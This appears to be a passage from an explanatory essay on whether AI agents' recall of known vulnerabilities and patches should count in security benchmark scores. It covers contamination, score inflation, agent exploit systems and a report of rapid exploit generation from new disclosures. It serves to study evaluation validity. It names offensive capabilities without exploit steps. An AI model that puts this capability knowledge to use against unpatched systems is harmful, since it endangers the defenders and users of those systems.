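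### Whether recall counts as skill

Security experts routinely rely on bugs they remember, though Endor Labs calls recall cheating. *Co-RedTeam* (2026), which describes a system of agents for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, uses the comparison with experts to justify giving the agents a long-term memory of vulnerability patterns, strategies and specific technical actions from earlier work. This comparison supports using experience in general, but not necessarily reciting one project's patch.

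Even very specific recall can be useful. If a project still contains a copy of OpenSSL from 2013, an agent that has memorized Heartbleed can find and repair the flaw faster than one that has to work it out. Attackers benefit in the same way, so an assessment of what a model could do to unpatched systems should include what it has memorized.

A score based on remembered exploits would be a poor guide to how well an agent can attack flaws disclosed after its training ended, because the agent has to work from the patch or advisory. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports research by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. This could leave defenders much less time to install a patch.

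The main objection to counting recalled patches toward a score is that recall doesn't help with unknown flaws. Suppose two agents each repair 60 of 100 old vulnerabilities. The first remembers none of them. The second remembers working patches for 25 and would have repaired only five of those 25 without them, so its score without memory is 40%. On new vulnerabilities of equal difficulty, the first agent should repair about 60% and the second about 40%. On unpatched copies of the original 100, both should repair 60%. The lower scores on CQSE's private Java code may partly reflect a difference of this kind.

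Recall should count if the score is meant to measure how well an agent handles old vulnerabilities that people haven't patched. Such a test should also include patched copies, to count false alarms. If the score is meant to predict success on undiscovered flaws or unfamiliar code, recall should not count, and the tester needs either an estimate of $s_0$ or vulnerabilities that the model can't have seen.

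When comparing two models, only the difference in their inflation matters. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions and again by their scores on the reworded ones. The rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. This would happen whether all the models had memorized the questions equally or none had. Xiao and Cheng also added deliberately contaminated models, one of which fell 17 places when a set of mathematics problems was reworded.

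Security models may differ more in what they recall. In Endor Labs' re-scoring, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 when recalled solutions were counted, but lower when they were excluded.
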